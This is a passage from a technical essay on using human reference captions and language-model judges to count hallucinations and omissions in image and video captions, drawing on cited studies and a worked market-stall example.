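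With the image check, this measure overestimated truthfulness by 11% and correlated with human ratings at 0.57. Without it, the measure underestimated truthfulness by 15% and the correlation fell to 0.39. Even long, careful captions therefore seem to omit enough true details to distort the scores. Some of the underestimate may also arise because the program matches facts by similarity of wording and could miss a paraphrase that the image check would accept.

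Modern machine-written captions can also be longer than their references. Wada and colleagues describe their human captions as covering nearly everything in each image. Those captions average 144 words, while the machine-written ones average 174.

In ARGUS, only a third of the sentences counted as hallucinations contradicted the human caption. About two-thirds were undetermined, which means only that the caption neither supports them nor rules them out. Rawal and colleagues take the undetermined sentences as a sign that models make things up, but they acknowledge that the judge may count a mention of a flower in the background as a hallucination because the human writer didn't mention it.

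To see how often this happens, they asked 26 graduate students to watch some of the videos and say whether they agreed with the judge about each sentence. On average the students agreed with 91% of the verdicts. They most often disagreed when the judge had called a visual detail a hallucination but the student could see it in the video.

This is fairly reassuring about ARGUS. If the judge had flagged half of the sentences, and every disagreement was about a flagged one, only about one flag in six would be wrong, and most of the undetermined sentences would be real inventions. However, the students could see the judge's verdict, and agreeing with a verdict is easier than reaching one independently. The share of wrong flags should also grow as captioning models improve, because better models invent less but still mention true details that the human writer left out. Consistent with this, undetermined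 sentences made up a larger share of the better models' errors in the ARGUS results.

Rawal and colleagues defend the false alarms as caution, arguing that a sentence the judge accepts is very likely to be true, which is useful when mistakes have serious consequences. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) supports the claim about accepted answers with results from question answering. Judging 624 answers by their references led to 5 wrong acceptances and 66 wrong rejections, mostly because the references were incomplete. A match with the reference is good evidence that a claim is true, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is false, and an error list made this way consists entirely of mismatches.

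### Other good descriptions

Even if a reference is correct and contains every fact its writer thought important, another writer could reasonably choose different facts. Madinei and colleagues measured how often people agree on one such choice, whether to mention a person. Two human captions of the same image agreed 93.1% of the time when somebody was visible and 82.8% of the time when nobody was.

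So if a judge used one person's caption as ground truth for another's, it would find an error in about 7% of cases about whether the picture contains a person, usually the first thing a viewer notices. These captions were single sentences of about 12 words, and a writer with a whole paragraph would rarely leave out a visible person. But a paragraph also involves many smaller choices, such as whether to mention the wet ground or the price sign, and people probably agree less about those.

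The choice of what to mention strongly affects the omission costs in ARGUS. The human captions average 477 tokens and the models' captions 234, so even a perfectly accurate model would have trouble fitting everything in the reference into half the space. But length can't be the whole explanation, because average caption length had almost no correlation with omission cost across the 23 models (0.09). The models were also told to describe the video in great detail, so a judge has some reason to expect a full account.

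The ARGUS references may also favour GPT-4o, one of the 23 models tested. Most of them come from an existing collection, for which GPT-4o wrote the first drafts and people then checked and corrected them. A person correcting a draft will remove false statements but may leave its choice of details much as it was, so GPT-4o could benefit if it tends to pick the same details again. Rawal and colleagues changed the judge to test whether GPT-4o favoured itself. This is a sensible check on the judge, but all five judges used the same references, so it could not reveal a bias in the references.

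A written standard can make the uniqueness premise more realistic. Fox and colleagues had two models grade how much it would matter if a note left out particular details. Without written criteria, the models' agreement was 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A different pair of models, given a written rubric, reached 0.66, but they graded different details, so the rubric may not explain the whole increase. The same approach could still work for captions. If the instructions require every caption to report all legible text, then a caption without the price sign has a real omission, even if another writer might have left the sign out.

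### Judges that do not follow the reference

Treating the reference as ground truth also requires a judge that follows it. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Judging Against the Reference*, using questions with short factual answers. They replaced the correct reference answer with a wrong one, then had each judge grade a true answer that matched the original reference and a false answer that matched the replacement. A judge that followed the reference would accept the false answer and reject the true one.

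Some replacements were random names or terms of the same kind, and others were plausible wrong answers. These are results for five of the thirteen judges on SciQ, a set of science questions:

| Judge | Accuracy, original reference | Accuracy, random replacement | Accuracy, original reference (plausible set) | Accuracy, plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 99.1% | 77.1% |
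| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 99.4% | 98.1% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 92.0% | 78.8% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B with reasoning | 99.0% | 85.2% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

A judge that ignored the reference and judged by the truth would score 0% after the replacement, and one that rejected both answers would score 50%. GPT-4o scored 49.8%, which suggests that it usually rejected both, accepting an answer only if it was true and matched the reference. Lee and colleagues found that the judges' accuracy fell most on the false answers that matched the wrong reference.

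The judges' own beliefs seem to cause the loss. When the replacement was a wrong answer that the judge had given, almost all the loss disappeared. The losses were larger when the replacement was a famous person, about whom a model has a lot of information, and smaller on questions about facts that change quickly. Firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss on SciQ with random replacements from 48.7 to 34.1 points. Asking it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points with random replacements but reduced it from 22.0 to 17.8 with plausible ones.

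This problem may be temporary. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points in the hardest of these tests, and the version of Qwen-3-30B trained to reason lost far less than the other version. The random replacements were also absurd in a way real references seldom are. For example, one named Joyce John II, who never played football, as the best goalkeeper.

A judge that rejects a false reference is factually right, but its scores are harder to interpret. Some verdicts are based on the reference and others on the judge's beliefs, and the total doesn't show how many there are of each. Two judges with different knowledge would then apply different standards, which removes one of the main advantages of having a reference.

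With captions, the greater danger is probably that the judge will follow a wrong reference. A language model may have strong expectations about chemistry from its training, but it has none about what was under the table in a particular photograph. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) tested a comparable case, in which judges checked the values that a model passes to a software tool. The experiment replaced the correct value in the reference with a wrong one and left the rest of the text unchanged. On two benchmarks, four judges became 15 to 57 percentage points less likely to accept correct values and 20 to 58 points more likely to accept wrong ones.

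### Where the premises hold

The three premises are most realistic when a question has one right answer that is already known. In *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026), judges graded numerical answers about a type of solar cell, and a program computed which answers were correct. With the answer key, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed with the program 99.4% of the time, accepting 0.1% of the wrong answers and rejecting 2.3% of the correct ones. Two small open models agreed with the program 88.4% and 85.0% of the time with the key, and could not reliably tell right answers from wrong ones without it. Even a perfect reference doesn't make up for a weak judge, since the smaller of these models accepted 17% of the wrong answers with the key.

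The advantage of having a reference disappears when many answers are acceptable. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested 14 models built for making quick decisions, as cheaper replacements for ordinary judges. On JudgeBench, which tests judges on questions with checkable answers, 11 of the 14 reached 90% to 93% accuracy with a reference, about the same as Claude Opus. On tasks that require following precise instructions, one of the models was right only 28% of the time with a reference, compared with 50% with a checklist of requirements. Kumar and colleagues found the same division between questions with one answer and news summaries.

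In a caption, a contradiction about a number or the words on a sign is like the questions, and an extra detail is like the summaries. An evaluator could therefore treat the reference as ground truth only for contradictions and ignore extra details.

Counting only claims that the reference contradicts as hallucinations would prevent most of the false alarms described here, but it would also miss many inventions. In ARGUS it would remove about two-thirds of the hallucinations counted, including all the real ones that the human caption doesn't contradict. In the market stall example, the reference contradicts none of the candidate's nine claims, so the judge would no longer wrongly flag the blue apron or the scales, but it would also miss the invented straw hat and bicycle.

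## The reference as a source of claims to verify

A judge can catch the hat and the bicycle without wrongly flagging the apron and the scales if it compares the description with the reference only to find claims to check, then uses the photograph to decide whether they are true. *ClaimDiff-RL* recommends this approach and calls the reference a "proposal mechanism".

### The procedure

A full version has six steps:

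1. Split the candidate and the reference into claims.
2. Match the two lists. This sorts the claims into shared claims, contradictions, extra details (in the candidate only) and missing facts (in the reference only).
3. Check each contradiction and each extra detail against the source.
4. Check each missing fact against the source too.
5. Discard missing facts that turn out to be false, claims that the source cannot settle, and facts too minor to matter.
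6. Count the candidate's false claims as hallucinations and the remaining missing facts as omissions.

When the candidate and the reference contradict each other, the source may support the candidate, the reference, both or neither. If it supports only the reference, the judge should count one hallucination and not also count the correct fact as an omission.

Splitting only the reference into claims saves work. *Where Do Long Captions Fail?* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that looks for each reference claim in the candidate and labels it supported, contradicted or missing. For the first two labels, the judge must also quote the passage it relied on, which makes the matching easy to audit. But the judge never examines sentences that match no reference claim. In captions from six models, such sentences made up 10% of the first quarter of a caption and 28% of the last quarter,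 on a weighted count. Some are filler and some are true details that the reference lacks. Sentences about the straw hat and the bicycle would also go unexamined.

In the market stall example, the full procedure leads to seven checks:

| Claim | Where it appears | In the photograph? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The apron is blue | candidate only | yes | no error |
| Scales stand on the table | candidate only | yes | no error |
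| The seller wears a straw hat | candidate only | no | hallucination |
| A bicycle leans against the stall | candidate only | no | hallucination |
| A handwritten sign gives the price | reference only | yes | omission |
| A boy sits on a crate | reference only | yes | omission |
| A dog lies under the table | reference only | no, it is a bag | discarded |

The judge reports four errors, and all four are real. It finds both hallucinations but only two of the five omissions.

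Some evidence suggests that a judge does better with both the source and a reference than with either alone. In *Toward Robust Hyper-Detailed Image Captioning*, Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o split captions into claims and check them using the image and a human caption. Its scores correlated at 70.2 (out of 100) with people's judgements of which caption was more factual. A method that uses only the reference reached 67.9, and one that uses only the image reached 62.5. The three methods were designed separately, so the differences may not come only from what each judge saw.

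The same study shows how unreliable the checking can be. GPT-4o accepted, on average, only 62.8% of the claims in human-written captions that the researchers regard as free of hallucinations. They attribute this to the model's limited understanding of images. But GPT-4o also had another person's caption of each image, and it may have rejected some true details because that caption lacked them.

### Checking the missing facts

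A judge that skips step 4 treats the reference as ground truth for omissions, even if its prompt includes a warning that the reference can be wrong. *ClaimDiff-RL* counts omissions this way, so it would list the dog as an omission.

Even a few errors in the reference can make up a large share of the missing facts. In the market stall example, only one of the eight reference claims is false, but that claim is one of the three missing facts. The same should happen whenever the candidate is good, because a good candidate includes most of the reference's true claims and few of its mistakes.

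Suppose a reference has 40 claims, two of them false, and the candidate includes 80% of the true claims and neither false one. The judge will report 9.6 omissions on average, two of which (21%) will be false. If a better candidate includes 95% of the true claims, the judge will report 3.9 omissions, and more than half will be false. Checking whether the missing claims are true therefore becomes more important as captions improve. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, the judge reported 0.80 omissions per caption. If one in ten human captions contained a false claim that the candidates left out, those claims would account for an eighth of that figure.

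The training prompt in *ClaimDiff-RL* comes closer to the full procedure. For every difference between the two captions, the judge has to decide which caption the image supports, and it can record an error for either or both. A judge following that prompt could attribute the error about the dog to the reference.

Step 4 can also discard a real omission, for example if the judge cannot find the boy behind the crates. A human caption is most useful for small or partly hidden things that people may notice but a model can't make out. An evaluator should therefore keep a list of the discarded facts and have a person check some of them.

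### Facts that neither text states

Even the full procedure does not cover the flower stall, the church tower or the empty crates, so if its checks are correct, the true number of omissions is at least the number it finds.

For the same reason, the procedure makes recall look too high. The two texts together contain nine of the twelve facts worth stating, and the candidate has seven of those nine. Its recall therefore appears to be 78%, but its true recall is seven of twelve, or 58%.

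The overlap between the candidate and the reference can be used to estimate how many facts both omit. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population in the same way. They catch, mark and release a sample, then catch another and count the marked animals. The candidate and the reference each have seven true facts, five of them shared, so the estimate is 7 × 7 ÷ 5, or 9.8 facts in total. The two texts together contain nine, which suggests that about one fact is missing from both, but three are. The formula assumes that the two texts select facts independently. In practice, people and models both tend to mention whatever is most striking, so their texts overlap more than they would by chance and the estimate is too low.

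### Hard cases

A judge can miss an error that the candidate and the reference share. Suppose a photograph shows four chairs. If the candidate mentions three and the reference five, the contradiction makes the judge count the chairs and find that both texts are wrong. If both mention three, the claims match and the judge doesn't count. Madinei and colleagues found that people and models both sometimes mentioned a person in images that showed nobody, which suggests that shared errors do happen. To catch them, the judge would have to check the matching claims as well.

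**The reference names a place that the image doesn't show.** The writer might know from the photograph's title that the market is in Lyon. If the candidate doesn't mention Lyon, the judge should discard the omission, because a model that saw only the image could not have known the location. If only the candidate mentions Lyon, the judge would discard that claim too under step 5, because the photograph can't confirm or refute it. That seems too generous when nothing in the image suggests Lyon, because an unsupported claim is a hallucination even if it happens to be true. The exemption should cover only claims for which the image offers some evidence, such as a claim that a blurred shape is a dog.

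The evaluator also has to decide what counts as the source. The captioning instructions in *ClaimDiff-RL* ask for the names of landmarks and celebrities and let the captioner use metadata, but the judge gets only the image and the two captions. A judge should have the same information about the image as the captioner.

A reference and a candidate don't contradict each other just because one is more specific. If the reference mentions oranges and the candidate mentions fruit, the candidate is correct but omits the kind of fruit. If the candidate mentions oranges and the reference mentions fruit, the candidate has an extra detail to check. Weak judges can handle this badly. In *Catching Hallucinated Citations in Video-LLM Question Answering* (2026), a small language model had to decide whether descriptions of video frames supported 40 claims. With a strict prompt, it rejected all 40, including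 one about a squirrel, which it rejected because the description mentioned a "squirrel character". With a prompt that allowed paraphrases, it accepted all 40.

Explicit rules can settle some of these cases in advance. A judge prompt in *Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines "two" as exactly two and a plural without a number as at least two. "Chairs" is therefore compatible with "four chairs", and the judge only has to decide whether the number was worth mentioning.

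**The image is ambiguous.** *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) let annotators label a sentence "unknown" if, for example, it described something too small to recognise or mentioned a smell, and excluded those sentences from the evaluation. Such cases may be common. In *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026), volunteers checked claims from two sets of captions against the images. They answered "uncertain" for 19.8% of the claims in one set and 21.3% in the other, but "no" for only 0% and 4.3%. The samples were small (111 and 47 judgements), but they show that the treatment of uncertain claims can affect the error rate more than the number of false claims does. For the first set, counting every unconfirmed claim as an error would give an error rate of about 20%, while the lenient rule in *ClaimDiff-RL* would give zero.

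Reporting the uncertain claims separately is better, but it still ignores the difference between a candidate with "possibly a dog" and one with just "a dog". Under a sensible rule in the *ClaimDiff-RL* training prompt, a hedge is an error if the image is clear but acceptable if the image is ambiguous.

A candidate description may omit a fact that is true but trivial. For example, a reference might mention that one corner of the price sign is bent. The photograph supports this, but few readers would call leaving it out an error. Someone therefore has to set a threshold of importance for the judge.

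### The threshold of importance

If nobody sets a threshold for what counts as an omission, the writer of the reference sets it by default, because every true fact in the reference that the candidate lacks becomes an omission. Someone who writes a long caption therefore sets a stricter standard than someone who writes a short one, probably without meaning to.

Designers can set the threshold instead. Hu and colleagues weight each reference claim by type: 1 for an object or a feature of the setting, 1.5 for an interaction and 2 for a visual detail. A caption would therefore gain twice as much from mentioning the colour of the apron as from mentioning the boy. These weights are a poor guide to what most readers need, though they may be reasonable for training a model to write detailed captions.

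Graders often disagree about importance when they have no written standard, as the models that graded omitted details for Fox and colleagues did.

The threshold can also affect which judge appears best. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared ways of judging answers to questions. Its labels treated an answer with only part of the reference's content as partly supported. Zhang then labelled 60 of the answers by hand, including ten incomplete answers to ambiguous questions, and considered nine of those ten fully supported. One question asked when the states ratified the 13th Amendment. The answer gave the correct date but left out the date of the amendment's passage, which was in the reference. With the hand labels, the method that had been most accurate became the least accurate.

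These are one person's labels for a small sample, but they show a pattern. Zhang agreed with the stricter labels on all ten incomplete answers to questions with a list of correct answers. Half a list is clearly incomplete, but a single date may be all the reader wanted. The threshold for a caption should likewise depend on its purpose, since a blind shopper may need the price on the sign and someone searching a photo library probably doesn't.

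An evaluator can make the threshold for omissions fairer by writing it down and grading the reference's facts before the judge sees any candidate caption. Otherwise the judge might excuse an omission because the rest of the caption is good. If the graders often disagree, the evaluator can report omissions at two thresholds, one for essential facts and one for all facts worth stating.

### Judges that lean on the reference

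A judge may rely on the reference even after being told it could be wrong. Kumar and colleagues' judge raised many more false alarms when it had a reference summary as well as the article. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) reports that informative text can draw a judge's attention away from the image.

One solution is to check each claim in a separate call that doesn't show the reference. Lee, Yoon and colleagues found that separating a claim from its surroundings helps. They asked a model whether each object it had mentioned in a caption was in the photo, one object at a time and without showing it the caption. They measured how often this method rated a hallucinated object as more likely to be absent from the photo than a real one, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. It scored 81.4, compared with 73.5 for the best of three alternatives.

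Hiding a text may not be enough. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Verification Mirage*, had six small open models answer questions about medical images and then check their own answers. On average, the models accepted 71% of their wrong answers. When they answered again without seeing their first answer, they repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it in 79% of cases. The models could not correct themselves because they misread the image the same way each time.

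A more specific question worked better. In Jin and colleagues' MirageCheck, the model answers the question again without seeing its first answer, then turns the disagreement between the two answers into a neutral question about the image. A fresh call answers that question without seeing either of the first two answers, and another call decides which of the two the new answer supports. The second answer determines what to look for but doesn't count as a vote.

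In the main results, MirageCheck accepted 39.5% of the wrong answers, compared with 58.9% for the strongest competing method (the abstract gives a smaller reduction, 14.6 points). Its balanced accuracy was only 61.2%, compared with 57.8% for the competitor and 50% for guessing. Medical images are also an unusually hard test. The models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points less often on general images.

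For captions, a human reference can provide the second answer. If the candidate mentions three chairs and the reference mentions four, the evaluator can ask a model that sees neither text how many chairs are in the image. This works even if the reference is wrong, because it is used only to identify that the number needs checking.

The judge still has to see the image accurately. Saito and colleagues tested 21 models on whether they could tell correct sentences from hallucinated ones, using only the image and the sentence. On the same scale from 50 to 100, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, averaged 79.8 across captions from eight models. On its own captions, it scored 54.2, close to guessing. No model scored above 62.2 on those captions, so the errors in them must be hard to detect, but several weaker models did better than Gemini. Jin and colleagues also found that every model they tested was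 more likely to accept its own wrong answers than those of other models. An evaluator should therefore avoid using a judge from the same family as the captioner. In *ClaimDiff-RL*, Gemini judged a captioner that had learned from Gemini's captions.

An evaluator can measure how much a judge relies on the reference by planting errors in it. *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?* (2026) does something similar with captions of scientific figures. It keeps about 70% of each caption correct and adds two or three false claims about secondary details, with numbers that are 20% to 40% off. A model then describes the figure while seeing the altered caption. Of the planted claims the model addresses, the share on which it follows the image is its resistance score. For a judge of captions, the equivalent would be how often it rejects a planted claim instead of reporting it as an omission from the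 candidate.

### Coverage, style and cost

Even if the judge checks everything correctly, the reference influences which errors it can find. *ClaimDiff-RL* lists this as a limitation. If the reference leaves out something important, the judge may not consider it, and if the reference includes odd details, the judge may compare the captions on points that hardly matter.

This can be unfair to some captioning models. Suppose one candidate omits only the boy and another omits only the flower stall. The judge counts one omission for the first and none for the second, only because the person who wrote the reference noticed the boy. Using the same reference for both doesn't solve the problem, because it favours models that choose details as that person does. The hallucination counts should be less biased, since the judge also checks every detail in a candidate that isn't in the reference. References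 by several people would reduce the bias but not remove it.

The procedure also takes more work than asking for a single score, especially if every check needs its own call. But whether a reference claim is true and how much it matters don't depend on the candidate, so an evaluator can settle both questions once for each image and reuse the answers for every caption. With 160 images, 40 reference claims per image and 20 captioning models, this takes 6,400 checks instead of 128,000.

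Checking the whole reference before seeing any candidate also prevents a candidate's wording from influencing the judge. This check catches errors that the reference and a candidate share. If the judge has already found that the reference is wrong about the three chairs, it can mark the same claim in any candidate as a hallucination.

### Judging the answer as a whole

A more basic objection is that splitting texts into claims may be unnecessary, because a carefully written prompt that asks for one overall verdict can do just as well. Zhang tested this by comparing four prompts. Each gave a model a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and asked it to decide in a single call whether the reference supported the candidate fully, partly or not at all. One prompt told the model to split the candidate into claims, another the reference, and a third both. The fourth, called holistic,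 told it to consider correctness, completeness and unsupported detail without splitting anything.

Zhang used 200 questions from each of three collections. TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions, ASQA has ambiguous questions with several answers, and QAMPARI has questions whose answers are lists. For each question, the judge saw an exact copy of the reference and a flawed answer. The flawed answers were false on TruthfulQA and incomplete on the other two. The table shows the range of accuracy for three judges, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini Flash Lite, and the average number of tokens GPT-4.1 used on ASQA.

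| What the judge splits | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI | Tokens per ASQA answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The candidate | 96–98% | 55–78% | 93–98% | 475 |
| Nothing (holistic) | 93–97% | 70–85% | 99–100% | 410 |
| The reference | 96–99% | 87–98% | 99–100% | 526 |
| Both | 97–98% | 76–90% | 98–99% | 701 |

The holistic prompt was better than splitting the candidate when answers were incomplete, and it was cheaper. On ASQA it was ahead by 7 to 16 points, including with a fourth judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The holistic prompt mentions completeness and the main prompt for splitting the candidate does not, but that doesn't seem to explain the gap. When Zhang added completeness to the splitting prompt and tested it with Opus on 50 answers, its accuracy stayed at 78%, while three versions of the holistic prompt scored 88% to 94%.

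Splitting the reference did even better on ASQA, beating the holistic prompt by 13 to 21 points with about 28% more tokens. This would be expected if finding omissions depends on a list from outside the candidate. The objection therefore applies to splitting only the candidate, not to splitting the reference. Splitting both in one call was less accurate on ASQA than splitting the reference alone, so it may be better to look for hallucinations and omissions in separate calls.

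These results cover short texts without images, and the references were treated as complete. Zhang created the incomplete answers artificially by keeping half of the reference's answers. On 100 answers that models had written freely, the judges that split the reference accepted only 19% to 36% of the full answers as complete, although some of those answers may have been incomplete. For all three judges, the holistic prompt agreed with the labels more often than splitting the candidate did, but it agreed at most 62% of the time.

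Zhang also scored only the overall verdict. A holistic prompt may be enough to judge whether an answer is acceptable or which of two captions is better. But correcting a caption, or counting its hallucinations and omissions separately, requires a list of errors that a person can check.

### What to report

An evaluator should publish enough detail for a reader to see where the counts came from. For the market stall, assuming that the evaluator checked the whole reference in advance, a report could look like this:

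| Item | Market stall |
|---|---|
| Claims in the candidate | 9: five shared, no contradictions, four extra details |
| Hallucinations | 2, both extra details |
| Claims in the reference | 8: seven true, one false |
| Omissions | 2 of the 7 true facts in the reference |
| Claims that the source could not settle | none |
| Facts discarded as too minor | none |
| Facts that neither text states | not searched for |

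Reporting contradictions and extra details separately would show whether the reference helps more with one than the other. Giving omissions as "2 of 7" shows that the count depends on what the reference contains. A reader who saw only "two omissions" might assume that the judge had searched the whole photograph.

The report should also state who wrote the reference, how long it is, who set the threshold of importance and how well the graders agreed. It should name the judge and the captioner, and state whether the judge could see the reference while checking claims against the image. Readers could better decide how far to trust the counts if the report also gave the judge's resistance to planted errors and its detection and false-alarm rates, measured on a sample that people have checked.

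## Substitutes for a human reference

Human references are expensive. The finance professionals who wrote questions and model answers for *No Free Labels* needed about an hour for each pair. Describing a photograph is quicker, but a developer checking a million captions can't pay someone to describe every image. A substitute must either propose facts that the candidate may have left out or got wrong, or give the judge a second opinion when it verifies a claim. Most substitutes that researchers have tested help more with verifying claims than with proposing facts.

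### References written by the judge

The substitute that takes the least work is a reference that the judge writes itself. *No Free Labels* compared judging with this kind of reference, with an expert's reference, and with no reference, using 160 questions about business and finance and 40 about mathematics and reasoning. Experts marked 1,200 model answers as correct or incorrect. In one test, five judges each saw a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question and had to pick the correct one. The table shows their agreement with the experts, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

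| Judge | Could answer: no reference | Could answer: own | Could answer: human | Could not answer: no reference | Could not answer: own | Could not answer: human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
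| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

A judge's own reference improved its agreement with the experts on questions it could answer, where it needed the least help. On questions it couldn't answer, its own reference made no difference for Phi-4 and lowered agreement for the other four judges, though some of these falls are within the margin of error. The human reference helped in both cases, but the comparison somewhat favours it because the experts had the same reference when they marked the answers.

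The experiment also tested references that people had deliberately made wrong and others taken from different questions. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, average agreement across the five judges was 0.69 with the human reference, 0.46 with none, 0.50 with one from another question and 0.21 with a wrong one. As expected, the wrong references mostly led the judges to reject correct answers, though the judges occasionally disregarded them.

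References written by models can be wrong. MT-Bench, a widely used test of chat models, came with reference answers by GPT-4 for its mathematics and reasoning questions. Researchers checked these 40 answers and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. Model judges also accepted wrong answers more often when they had written the answers themselves, and this gap was especially large when they used their own reference or none.

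These questions each had one right answer, but *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* tested self-written references on open-ended questions about images, where a judge chooses the better of two answers. The judges made little use of the image. On one of two benchmarks, removing it lowered GPT-4o's agreement with people only from 66.5% to 65.5%. The judges favored the more informative answer, meaning the one with more detail, explanation or context. GPT-4o agreed with people 85.3% of the time when people had preferred the more informative answer, but only 26.3% when they had preferred the less informative one. In many of the latter cases, the judge answered correctly when asked the question directly but chose the wrong answer when judging.

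One substitute for a human reference is to have the judge answer the question first and use its answer as the reference. For GPT-4o, this raised agreement from 26.3% to 31.8% when the less informative answer was better, but lowered it from 85.3% to 80.7% when the more informative answer was better. Overall agreement fell slightly. Across eight judges, the average change was −0.4 points on one benchmark and +1.0 on the other. Having the judge write a caption of the image instead did no better.

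Both remedies failed because the judge wrote its text without seeing the candidates, so the text often lacked details that the candidates mentioned. In one case, the judge rejected an answer for correctly giving the position of a sign that its own reference had left out. With a caption, the judge tended to make the opposite mistake, accepting details that couldn't be checked against the caption.

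The researchers' own method, BIRCH, builds the reference from the candidate answers. The judge corrects each answer against the image, merges the corrected versions into one text, and compares the original answers with it. This raised all eight judges' agreement with people on both benchmarks, by 2.6 to 9.8 points, and took about twice as long as ordinary judging. It did not eliminate the bias, as GPT-4o still agreed with people only 45.3% of the time when the less informative answer was better.

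BIRCH is a good way to verify claims, but it can't add a fact that no candidate mentions. If a judge corrected the market stall caption this way, it would keep the apron and the scales and remove the hat and the bicycle. The corrected text would still lack all five omitted facts, so comparing the caption with it would reveal both hallucinations but none of the omissions. Merging in corrected captions from other models would help if those captions mentioned the boy or the sign.

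### Lists built with detection tools

Software that detects objects can also supply a list, without a language model deciding what to mention. Wysoczańska, Buch and colleagues (2025), in *OVFact*, use such tools to estimate both precision and recall. A language model first extracts the objects that a caption mentions. An object detector and a segmentation model, which labels regions of an image, then look for each one, and an object counts as real if either tool finds it:

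precision = objects in the caption that the tools find ÷ all objects in the caption

For recall, the tools search the image for 2,792 kinds of object, drawn from four public datasets. Everything they find goes on a list. A text model then measures how similar each listed object is to each object in the caption:

recall = average, over the listed objects, of the similarity to the closest object in the caption

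The tools therefore take over both steps, proposing objects for the recall list and verifying the objects in the caption.

This recall averages how similar each listed object is to the closest object in the caption, so an omitted object can still add to the score. Suppose the tools find an awning, oranges, scales and a tower at the market stall, and the caption mentions all but the tower. If the similarity between "tower" and the closest object in the caption is 0.6, recall is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.6) ÷ 4, or 90%, even though the caption omits a quarter of the listed objects. Adding an object to a caption, even an invented one, can never lower recall and may raise it, although an invented object should lower precision.

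Wysoczańska and colleagues had people compare captions from four models, two at a time. The precision score matched people's choice of the more accurate caption in 72.1% of cases, and the recall score matched their choice of the more descriptive one in 80.7%. An earlier measure, ALOHa, matched their choice on accuracy in only 48.6% of cases, even with human references. Judging by the percentages for individual pairs of models, there were only about 70 comparisons for accuracy. The recall result doesn't show that the tools identified what was missing, because longer captions usually seem more descriptive to people and also mention more objects for the formula to match.

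In a check by Wysoczańska and colleagues, the tools found only 72% of the objects that people had described in detailed captions, so even a perfect caption might have a precision of about 72%. The tools had difficulty with distant, very specific or partly hidden objects, which a captioner is also likely to leave out. The method deals only with objects and their visible attributes, so it would not detect that a caption omits the fact that the customer is holding out a banknote. It also counts every object on the list equally, regardless of importance. Wysoczańska and colleagues propose taking the list from human captions when reliable ones are available.

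A list of questions can cover more than objects. In CapProbe, Huang and colleagues have a language model answer questions about the whole scene from the caption alone. In *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) first have an image generator draw a picture from the caption, then have a vision-language model answer questions about that picture. If the caption omits the boy, he will probably be missing from the picture, and a question about him will get the wrong answer. But a generator might add a price sign to a market stall without being told to, which would hide the caption's omission of the sign.

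In this method, the proposals are questions that models wrote after looking at the original image, about 15 per image. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their automatic filtering may have favoured easy questions, and they have not directly compared the scores with human judgements of captions. Wysoczańska and colleagues did make that comparison for an older measure that redraws the image. Its results matched human judgements only 52.7% of the time for accuracy and 55.4% for descriptiveness, though image generators have improved since then.

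### Judges trained to score without references

A developer can also use references to train a judge that later works without them. Dipta, Wu and Tripathi (2025), in *Advancing Reference-free Evaluation of Video Captions with Factual Analysis*, did this with a judge called VC-Inspector. They took human captions of videos and had a language model replace some of the objects and actions with plausible alternatives, such as "jumping" for "standing". A formula then gave each altered caption a score:

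score = 1 − (objects and actions changed ÷ all objects and actions in the caption)

They converted the scores to a scale from 1 to 5 and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model, on 44,000 of these captions. The judge learned to give the score and an explanation of which objects and actions in the caption were wrong. A small version trained without the explanations agreed less with people.

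The larger version of VC-Inspector reached a Kendall's tau of 42.6 (multiplied by 100) on a standard set of human-rated video captions, up from 34.7 before training. Tong and colleagues' much larger GPT-4o judge scored 39.4 without a reference and 44.9 with one, though some of the videos were no longer available when VC-Inspector was tested.

None of this tests omissions. The training captions contain substitutions but no deletions. The formula gives full marks to any unaltered human caption, however few details it includes, and would still do so if half the caption's facts were simply deleted. VC-Inspector is therefore trained to check the facts in a caption but not to identify facts it should have included. Dipta and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on substitutions and suggest adding other kinds of error.

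MSD-Score, by contrast, has a term for omissions. Kan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MSD-Score*, represent small patches of the image and pieces of the caption as vectors, then group each set into a few clusters. This gives two probability distributions, one for the image and one for the text. A standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence shows how poorly one distribution accounts for the other, and it gives different results in the two directions:

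coverage = KL(image ‖ text), which should be high when the caption leaves out visual content

support = KL(text ‖ image), which should be high when the caption contains things that the image does not

mismatch = β × coverage + (1 − β) × support

The final score is the overall similarity of the image and the caption, minus a small multiple of the mismatch. The weight β depends on the caption's length L:

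β = 1 ÷ (1 + exp((L − 20) ÷ 3))

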